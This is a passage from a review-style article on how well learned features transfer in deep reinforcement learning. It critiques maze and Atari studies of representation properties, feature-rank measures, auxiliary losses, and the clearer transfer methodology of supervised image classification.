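| *Space Invaders* | 0.228 | 6.908 | 30 times |
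| *Breakout* | 0.229 | 6.034 | 26 times |

Sparsity and orthogonality also rose significantly, and diversity rose slightly. High complexity reduction and medium diversity match the best maze trunks.

Dynamics awareness didn't follow the pattern seen in the mazes. It rose in *Freeway*, dropped significantly in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, and ended at a medium-low level in all three games. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a maze's walls and *Freeway*'s traffic behave the same way throughout a game, whereas a successful player of *Space Invaders* or *Breakout* steadily destroys the objects on the screen. In those two games, a well-trained trunk might therefore give similar features to states far apart in time. The researchers conclude that high dynamics awareness may be useful only in some environments.

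The Atari test can't show which properties matter for transfer, because it compares trained trunks with untrained ones. Training changes many properties of a network, and almost any successful training would probably make values easier to compute from the features. A stronger test would compare several trained trunks that transfer to different degrees, as the maze study did.

### Why the correlations are weak evidence

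Across all the maze trunks, high complexity reduction goes with good transfer partly because FTA trunks have both. The same pattern would appear if something else that FTA changes, such as the larger value head, improved transfer. Comparing only trunks with the same activation function avoids this problem, but the results then differ between the two groups. The ReLU trunks that transferred best had high complexity reduction for their group, while the best FTA trunks had low complexity reduction for theirs.

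Complexity reduction also depends on the scale of the features. If we multiply every feature by 10 and divide the head's first-layer weights by 10, the network outputs the same values, but L falls to a tenth. FTA makes distances large by design. With the study's settings, two states are about 13 apart if each of the 32 trunk outputs falls in well-separated bins for the two states, whatever the trunk has learned. The true values lie between 0 and 1, so the slope between those states can't be much more than 0.08. FTA's high complexity reduction may therefore reflect its output format as much as what the trunk learned. Wang and colleagues did correct the diversity measure for scale.

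Dividing by L_max makes each trunk's score depend on the worst trunk in the sample. If L is 5 for one trunk and between 0.03 and 0.3 for the rest, the rest all score between 0.94 and 0.994. Without the worst trunk, they would score between 0 and 0.9. Their order stays the same, but labels such as "high" and "medium" don't carry over to another study. The researchers also used the average slope rather than the usual maximum slope, partly because the average correlated better with transfer. A measure chosen this way will tend to look more predictive in the same data than in new data.

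A more basic problem is that complexity reduction and diversity use the values from the training task. A trunk whose only feature is the training task's value, multiplied by 100, has an L of no more than 0.01, so it scores extremely well on complexity reduction, but it would be nearly useless for a distant goal. In the master's thesis *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties* (2020), Wang, the maze study's first author, had measured both properties again after the head learned a new task. For trunks trained without an auxiliary loss, complexity reduction fell on a dissimilar task. This measurement is more relevant to transfer, but it requires training on the new task, which a predictive score is supposed to avoid.

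Finally, the six measures aren't independent. In Miahi's data, complexity reduction and diversity had a correlation of 0.90, and each had a correlation of nearly 0.6 with orthogonality. Having several measures also makes it easy to explain a result afterwards. With ReLU, Miahi's Laplacian loss, an extra loss for states close in time, raised dynamics awareness, orthogonality and sparsity but transferred worst of all the losses, which Miahi attributes to lower diversity and complexity reduction. With FTA, it raised diversity but transferred slightly worse, which Miahi attributes to lower dynamics awareness. When shifted images were removed from the contrastive loss ATC, the result was explained by orthogonality. If five measures moved up or down at random and independently, at least one would move in the direction that fits the result 97% of the time.

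### Losses designed to raise the scores

Training features to have certain properties is a better test than looking for those properties afterwards. Miahi designed two auxiliary losses for this purpose. Neither needs an auxiliary head, because both act directly on the features. One aims at dynamics awareness and orthogonality:

L_aux = average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + β · average of [ (φ(sᵢ)·φ(sⱼ))² − ‖φ(sᵢ)‖² − ‖φ(sⱼ)‖² ]

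The first average covers successive states and pulls their features together. The other covers random pairs of states and favours feature vectors that are long and at right angles to each other. The second loss keeps the average over random pairs but replaces the first average with the slope L, so it is meant to reduce complexity and increase orthogonality.

| Trunk | Loss for dynamics awareness and orthogonality | Loss for complexity reduction and orthogonality |
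|---|---|---|
| ReLU (32 features) | Much better, about as good as ATC | Better |
| ReLU (640 features) | Better, but still no better than scratch | Worse than a random trunk |
| FTA (640 features) | Better | Much worse |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, each comparison is with the same trunk trained without an auxiliary loss. With the dynamics-awareness loss, the small ReLU trunk transferred about equally well to near and distant goals, unlike most ReLU trunks. The complexity-reduction loss drove complexity reduction to its maximum in all three trunks. In the larger ReLU trunk, orthogonality and sparsity both came close to 1, and transfer collapsed. This agrees with the earlier finding that extreme values are bad for transfer.

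Of the maze experiments, these come closest to intervening on the properties, and they give some support to the idea that the properties matter. But each loss changed several properties at once. Both losses improved the small ReLU trunk, but both include the orthogonality term, which may explain much of the gain and which Miahi didn't test alone. Miahi also adjusted the loss weight for each kind of trunk, from 1 for the small ReLU trunk to 0.0001 for FTA, whereas each of the original eight losses had a single weight. Finally, Miahi tested the losses on the same maze and goals that had led to them, so their success there doesn't show that the properties matter elsewhere.

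The dynamics-awareness loss also has almost the same formula as the Laplacian loss, which transferred worst with ReLU. The Laplacian loss treats all later states as neighbours, with nearer ones more likely, while the dynamics-awareness loss counts only the next state. In the small ReLU trunk, both losses raised dynamics awareness and orthogonality, so these two properties can't distinguish one of the best ReLU trunks from the worst. Diversity and complexity reduction could, because both rose with the dynamics-awareness loss and fell with the Laplacian loss.

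Wang's earlier thesis tested the measures, with slightly different formulas, in a maze and in a grid with red and green fruit, where an agent first learned to collect green fruit and then had to collect red. High orthogonality was associated with good transfer in both environments, although features could also transfer well without it. Dynamics awareness was associated with transfer in the maze but not in the fruit task. Complexity reduction could be misleadingly high when an agent had failed to learn, because its values were all small and so were the slopes between them. Saving trunks only after success, as the maze study did, reduces this problem.

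### Whether feature rank predicts performance

Recent work on deep reinforcement learning often uses a different measure, the rank of the features, on the assumption that features spanning more directions are healthier. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) interprets a high rank as a sign of diverse features. Exact rank is sensitive to tiny values, so researchers use approximations based on the singular values of the feature matrix. Suppose these are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and every feature averages zero over the states. Four definitions in current use then give different answers:

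| Definition of rank | Result |
|---|---|
| Singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum | 4 |
| Singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares | 3 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1 | 2.2 |
| The same, with squared singular values | 1.2 |

A rank of 3 in one study may therefore mean something different in another.

Much of the evidence that rank matters is correlational. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), deeper networks had lower rank, more inactive units and lower returns. They also had vanishing gradients, so low rank may have been a symptom of failed training rather than its cause. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a new agent with DQN on a simplified version of *Breakout*. The new agent's rank was high almost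 from the start, while DQN's started near 107 out of 128 and took about 40 million steps to approach 119. The new agent's lead in score was largest during those steps. The researchers say their experiments can't establish causality.

*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it changed the features deliberately. It trained agents on ten Atari games with an extra penalty that spreads the features' variance evenly across directions. Rank rose and scores improved, but the penalty also left fewer units inactive, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand, so the higher scores may not come from rank alone.

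Other studies found that higher rank did not help, or even hurt. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) trained networks that predict their own future features for use in planning. In all four environments, a change to the training loss that lowered rank also raised the planning success rate, and the two environments with the largest drops in rank had the largest gains. The proposed explanation is that the relevant information had few dimensions, and a loss that forced the features to use more of them hurt performance. In *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), 18 of 192 image-recognition networks kept a high rank throughout training, and all 18 had failed to learn. Their gradients had fallen to zero, so they stayed as they were at the start. This matters for frozen features because an untrained trunk can have a high rank and still be useless.

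The result can also depend on where and when researchers measure rank. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) introduced an image encoder that improved Atari scores. Its rank was higher than the standard encoder's in the deeper convolutional layers but about the same in the first and last layers, so measuring only the last layer would have missed the difference. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of network that control walking robots, measuring how many independent directions of change in the observations affect the robot's actions. Over all states, the two kinds had nearly the same rank, 9.77 and 9.85. But the first kind's rank was 1.36 higher in states with most feet in the air than in states with most feet on the ground, while the second's was only 0.11 higher. The first kind also moved more smoothly, but ten trained policies are too few to establish that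 the rank difference explains this.

Measures based on inactive units may also be informative in one type of network but fail in another, just as the maze measures behaved differently for ReLU and FTA. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that the standard test, which looks for units with near-zero output, works poorly in newer networks with residual connections and normalisation.

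Linear probes like those in Allchin's study did better in one study described by Echchahed and Castro, where probe scores correlated strongly with how well agents later performed. But the researcher has to know in advance which facts matter. In Wang's thesis, features that let a probe read the agent's position more accurately transferred better in the maze but not in the fruit task.

### Degrading a representation on purpose

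Most of the studies of rank measure performance on the training task. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of measure more directly. Its agents learned to reach any given goal in a maze from a fixed set of recorded experience. Each goal was represented by its distances to up to 256 landmarks, and the paper measured quality by how accurately the true distance between a state and a goal could be recovered from these numbers.

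Exact distances were no better overall than learned approximations. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the other three didn't all favour the same side. A further experiment added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances and kept everything else the same. Under the strongest noise on distant goals, the representation tended to rank those goals in reverse (correlation with the true order: −0.41). Yet success fell by only 6.4 percentage points for one learning algorithm and 5.1 for the other. Across the noise settings, the correlation between representation quality and success was between 0.21 and 0.27, not distinguishable from zero.

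Changing the agent's representation of its own position had a much larger effect. Adding sines and cosines of its coordinates to the observation raised one algorithm's success rate with a four-legged robot in a large maze from 32% to 84%. These features add no information beyond the coordinates, but they make nearby positions easier to tell apart.

The experiment shows that a sensible measure of quality can vary widely with little effect on performance when something else limits the agent. It didn't involve auxiliary losses or frozen features, so it doesn't show that the maze study's six properties are irrelevant. To run a similar test for auxiliary losses, researchers could take one good frozen trunk, lower its diversity or dynamics awareness in small steps while changing its other properties as little as possible, and retrain the head after each step. Garcin and colleagues remark that few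 researchers have studied the learned features themselves, while many have proposed new losses for learning them.

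## Why supervised learning has a clearer account of transfer

Researchers often say that what makes features reusable is better understood in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues argue that methods of analysis from supervised learning are hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the consequences of an action arrive late and successive observations resemble one another. Supervised learning's advantage is clearer in measurement than in prediction. In image classification, researchers can measure how well each layer of a network transfers and separate the causes of any drop in performance, but they still can't reliably tell in advance which network or combination of training tasks will suit a new problem.

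### Transfer measured layer by layer

In supervised learning, a network trains on inputs with known answers, such as photographs labelled with what they show. The photographs and labels stay the same throughout training. For images, the usual dataset is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted to find out where in a network features stop being reusable. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, they split these classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained the new layers on B. They did this for every number of copied layers from one to seven.

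Their control experiment was the same, except that the frozen layers came from the network trained on B itself. Those features already suited the task, so any loss of accuracy had to come from splitting the network.

| Frozen layers | Copied from the same task (control) | Copied from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| 3 to 5 | Worse, especially at 4 and 5 | Worse, mostly because of the split |
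| 6 and 7 | Nearly back to normal | Worse, mostly because the features had specialised |

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at the middle layers to co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that fit on their own. The problem nearly disappeared with six or seven layers frozen because so little was left to relearn.

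They also split the classes into man-made and natural objects to make the two tasks as different as possible. Accuracy had dropped by 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the random halves. With frozen random weights, accuracy was near chance once three or more layers were random. These figures come from a 2014 network that is small by today's standards, but the design is still a good model for transfer experiments because each control rules out a specific explanation.

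### A shared test for frozen features

A simpler test has since become standard, in which the experimenter freezes the whole trunk and fits a linear probe that classifies images from its features. With fixed features and labels, the usual classification loss has no local minima worse than the global one, so careful training should give nearly the same result every time. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applied a strict version to five models on 19 datasets. All five had the same architecture and probe settings, which kept network capacity from confounding the comparison.

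*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning. Few findings in reinforcement learning are that regular. But the frozen-feature result depended heavily on how the networks were trained, because many common forms of regularisation slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but made the features much worse for transfer.

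Self-supervised features, learned without labels, now come close to supervised ones on this test. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet for a linear classifier on frozen features, up from 87.3% for its predecessor, DINOv2. The best supervised network in the comparison reached 89.5% under a slightly different protocol. A state-of-the-art object detector built on the frozen DINOv3 trunk had 100 million trainable parameters, compared with 300 million for the smallest competing detector.

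### What supervised learning hasn't settled

The ranking of training methods is less stable than the test used to compare them. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku et al., 2025) compared twelve self-supervised methods that all used the same kind of network. DINO came first on ImageNet's validation images, with 75.1% accuracy, but seventh on a set of artistic renditions of the same objects. MoCo, a contrastive method, rose from third to first. So the same features can look best or mediocre depending on the test images, much as the maze trunks did on near and distant goals.

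Predicting transfer without running the transfer experiment is harder still. Researchers have proposed scores that use a network's features on a new dataset to estimate how well it will do there after fine-tuning. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examines the benchmark on which these scores look successful. The best score had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the networks' actual ranking after fine-tuning. A fixed list, ordered mainly by network size and ignoring the new dataset, reached 0.91. Most of the scores did much worse once the larger versions of each network were removed. The measures in the maze study had a related weakness, since they largely separated FTA trunks from ReLU ones.

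Nor do researchers know in general which tasks help each other when one network learns several. Training on two tasks can make both worse, and ten tasks form 1,023 possible groups, too many to try. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, start from the gradients of the shared layers. Without momentum, their score for the effect of task i on task j at one training step is

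z = η·(gᵢ·gⱼ) / Lⱼ

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ and gⱼ are the two tasks' gradients, and Lⱼ is the current loss on task j. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), η is 0.1 and Lⱼ is 4, the score is −0.05, so a step for task i raises the loss on task j by about 5%. Averaged over training, these scores correlate well with the true gains but miss more complicated interactions. Ayman and colleagues therefore also train some groups in full and use the results to correct the predictions. Their method beats earlier ones, at the cost of those extra runs. The score also only measures help on the tasks in training. Applied to an auxiliary loss, it could show whether the loss is helping the value loss now, but not whether the features will suit a new task.

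Studies disagree even about the size of the problem. *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) trained networks to forecast how business processes would continue, and found that the choice of task combination made little or no difference. A 2019 study of similar forecasts found that combining predictions of categories and times tended to hurt performance.

Published results can also be hard to reproduce. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) retrained I-JEPA, a method that predicts the features of hidden parts of an image, at two network sizes. The retrained networks scored 3.4 and more than 7 percentage points below the published results. The same evaluation code reproduced the published score of a network released by I-JEPA's developers, so the researchers could attribute the gap to training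 rather than evaluation.

### The same experiments on Atari

Tyo and Lipton applied Yosinski's design to Rainbow agents on three Atari games. Their same-game transplants correspond to the control in the table. Relearning only the last layer or two was easy on ImageNet, but in these transplants it failed in *River Raid* and gained nothing in *Berzerk*. Learning good features may not have been the hard part of *Berzerk*.

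Transfer was also asymmetric. With two frozen layers, features from *Berzerk* helped in *Krull*, but features from *Krull* made no real difference in *Berzerk*. Three games are too few to say why. Tyo and Lipton suggest that features from simpler games may help in more complex ones.

Farebrother and colleagues had already found that DQN's learned behaviour transferred poorly. They trained agents on the default version of a game and tested them on another version without further learning. On a version of *Freeway* that differs only in that some cars change speed, these agents scored 15.8, while agents trained on that version scored 29.9. In *Breakout* with hidden bricks, the corresponding scores were 43.4 and 67.6. On the *Freeway* versions with heavier traffic, scores rose and then fell as training on the default version continued, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

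These tests transferred the whole network, so they show that the policies were narrow but not whether the features were also narrow. The gains from fine-tuning after regularisation suggest that some features were reusable.

### Why the tests are harder to read in reinforcement learning

Researchers can test frozen features in classification by fitting a linear layer. In reinforcement learning, they usually train a second agent, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the features.

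Bootstrapped targets are one reason a head can fail on adequate features. Suppose a frozen trunk outputs a single feature, which is 1 in state s and 2 in the next state, s′. There is no reward anywhere, so the true values are zero, and the head represents them exactly when its one weight, w, is 0. Now start at w = 1 and train repeatedly on the step from s to s′, with γ = 0.99. The estimate at s is w and its target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so the update pushes w up. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% each time and reaches about 2.5 after ten updates. Training on what happens after s′ would pull w down again, but an agent that learns from stored experience doesn't necessarily see both steps equally often. A classifier can't diverge this way, because its labels don't depend on its weights. Whether something similar happened in *River Raid* is unknown.

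Yosinski's networks trained on the same photographs whichever layers they had inherited, but an agent's features also change its training data, because they affect its actions, and its actions determine what it sees next. Shelhamer and colleagues saw this effect in *Pong*, where they trained a trunk to infer the agent's actions from successive frames. Pretraining the trunk on frames from an agent that moved at random did not help, which on its own would have suggested that the loss was at fault. Training with the same loss alongside the reward, on frames from the improving agent, beat the baseline.

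When rewards are rare, an agent's score can understate or exaggerate the value of its features. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested agents on Lasertag, a 3D game in which an agent that moves at random often sees opponents but rarely tags one. An agent that learned only from reward stayed at an average score of zero. With a contrastive loss, the agent learned what opponents looked like before it ever scored, and its score rose. Because the baseline was zero, it's impossible to say how much better the features were. In a game where the agent never finds a reward, even good features would score zero.

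Reinforcement-learning runs vary widely and take a long time. On the *Freeway* version with more and faster traffic, Farebrother and colleagues' five agents trained from scratch averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Since scores can't be negative, one run must have scored more than 20 while the other four scored close to zero. A sixth run would have raised the average to nearly 8 if it matched the best one, or lowered it to about 4 if it matched the rest. Tyo and Lipton's 111 runs took more than 35 days but included only three per condition. Supervised experiments can be slow too, and each of Yosinski and colleagues' networks took nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor. But their fine-tuned networks scored almost the same from different random starts, so a few runs were enough.

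A better score can also come from better exploration. On that same version of *Freeway*, an agent that repeats the single best action, presumably moving up, averages 5.0, about what DQN scored after 50 million frames of training. Fine-tuned agents probably reached rewards early because they had learned to move up in the default version. An auxiliary loss could also affect exploration, because any change to the features changes the actions of an agent that has learned little. If those actions happen to reach the reward sooner, the score improves even if the features are no more reusable.

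Finally, there is no agreed test of a good representation. Wang and colleagues define a good representation as one that transfers. Echchahed and Castro list several other criteria, including that states with similar features should have similar values, that few features should be active at a time, and that noise in the observation shouldn't affect the features. How good a trunk appears can also depend on the head. The maze features, for example, failed with linear value heads but worked with deeper ones. Stooke and colleagues found that accuracy on the auxiliary task wasn't a reliable test either. Their encoders often picked out the correct later frame more than 90% of the time, but this accuracy wasn't strongly related to how well agents then learned. Randomly shifting the images often lowered the accuracy but improved the agent.

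### Bringing the supervised recipe over

The natural response is to train the features separately on fixed data, as in computer vision. Shelhamer and colleagues did this in 2016 for six Atari games. They collected 100,000 transitions from a random agent in each game, trained the trunk on several self-supervised tasks, and then trained an ordinary agent on reward, starting from that trunk. This also avoided choosing a weight for the auxiliary loss, a choice that can confound joint training.

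On average, pre-trained agents reached 95% of the best score 1.4 times as fast. The benefit was largest early in training, when the agent still behaved much like the random agent that had supplied the data. No single pre-training task was consistently best. Pre-training an agent to spot a frame that didn't belong in a sequence led to 105% of the baseline's final score in *Q\*bert* and 37% in *Breakout*. Combining three tasks was the safest choice. With only three runs per condition, some of this variation may be noise.

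They also ran the test in reverse, freezing features that agents had learned from reward alone and training new heads on the self-supervised tasks. On most of these tasks, accuracy was more than 30% lower than when they trained the whole network on the task, so the features seemed narrowly tuned to reward.

Stooke and colleagues went further and trained the image encoder only with ATC, the contrastive loss that the maze study later used, while the agent learned to act from reward. This worked about as well as ordinary training, or better, on all six simulated control tasks, in the 3D environments and in five of eight Atari games. It did worse in the other three, notably *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, where adding ATC to the reward signal or using it only to set the encoder's starting weights worked better. A general-purpose loss can therefore replace reward as the source of visual features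 in many environments, but not all.

They also proposed a test modelled on linear probing, in which researchers train an encoder on demonstrations from agents that have already learned the task, freeze it, and train a new agent on top. Every loss is compared on the same data, which removes one of the problems above. But the new agent still has to learn by reinforcement, and the test requires an agent that is already competent.

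Frozen encoders transferred well between similar environments. One trained on four control tasks worked at least as well on four others as end-to-end learning did. On Atari, an encoder trained on seven games generally gave weaker results on the eighth, but clearly better results than random weights. Doubling the number of filters in an encoder for all eight games recovered part of the lost performance, so limited capacity was one cause.

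### Whether the gap is closing

Since 2024, reinforcement-learning researchers have adopted more of the methods used in supervised learning, including larger shared datasets and comparisons in which only the encoder differs. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 10 million transitions from 50 Atari games and tested it on environments that differed from those games to varying degrees. Objectives that taught it to identify objects and follow change over time helped across different environments. Objectives tied to the task, such as predicting reward, helped only in environments similar to the training games. This comparison is the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to the split between man-made and natural classes on ImageNet, and its result agrees with the poor transfer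 of reward prediction in the maze.

In their robot experiments, Hung and colleagues trained every agent with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and varied only the encoder's starting weights. One set came from the smallest DINOv2 model, which had learned from 142 million images, and another from value learning on recorded data. They could therefore attribute any gap in learning speed to the pre-training, which is hard to do when whole agents differ.

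*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents on larger sets of tasks. MR.Q, which predicts its own next features, consistently matched or beat Newt, which is built around a learned model of the environment, on four groups of tasks including Atari and simulated robots. The agents differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictive losses. The study tested transfer by fine-tuning trained agents on new environments, which is a weaker test than freezing the features.

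Tests with frozen features exist but are still small. In *RAIL* (2026), a teacher and a student receive different observations of the same environment and learn matching features. The researchers froze the encoders, changed the task (for instance, by rewarding a different kind of object), and trained a new policy on the teacher's observations alone. In all three small environments they tried, this policy, paired with the student's frozen encoder, did at least as well as a student that learned the new task from scratch. As in the maze, only the task changed and the observations stayed the same.

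*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reused frozen encoders to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a large maze. The new policy succeeded 23.0% of the time, but this was a single run. The encoders had already trained for 50 million steps, while the agent trained from scratch had only 25 million in total, so the experiment couldn't show whether reusing the features reduced the total experience needed.
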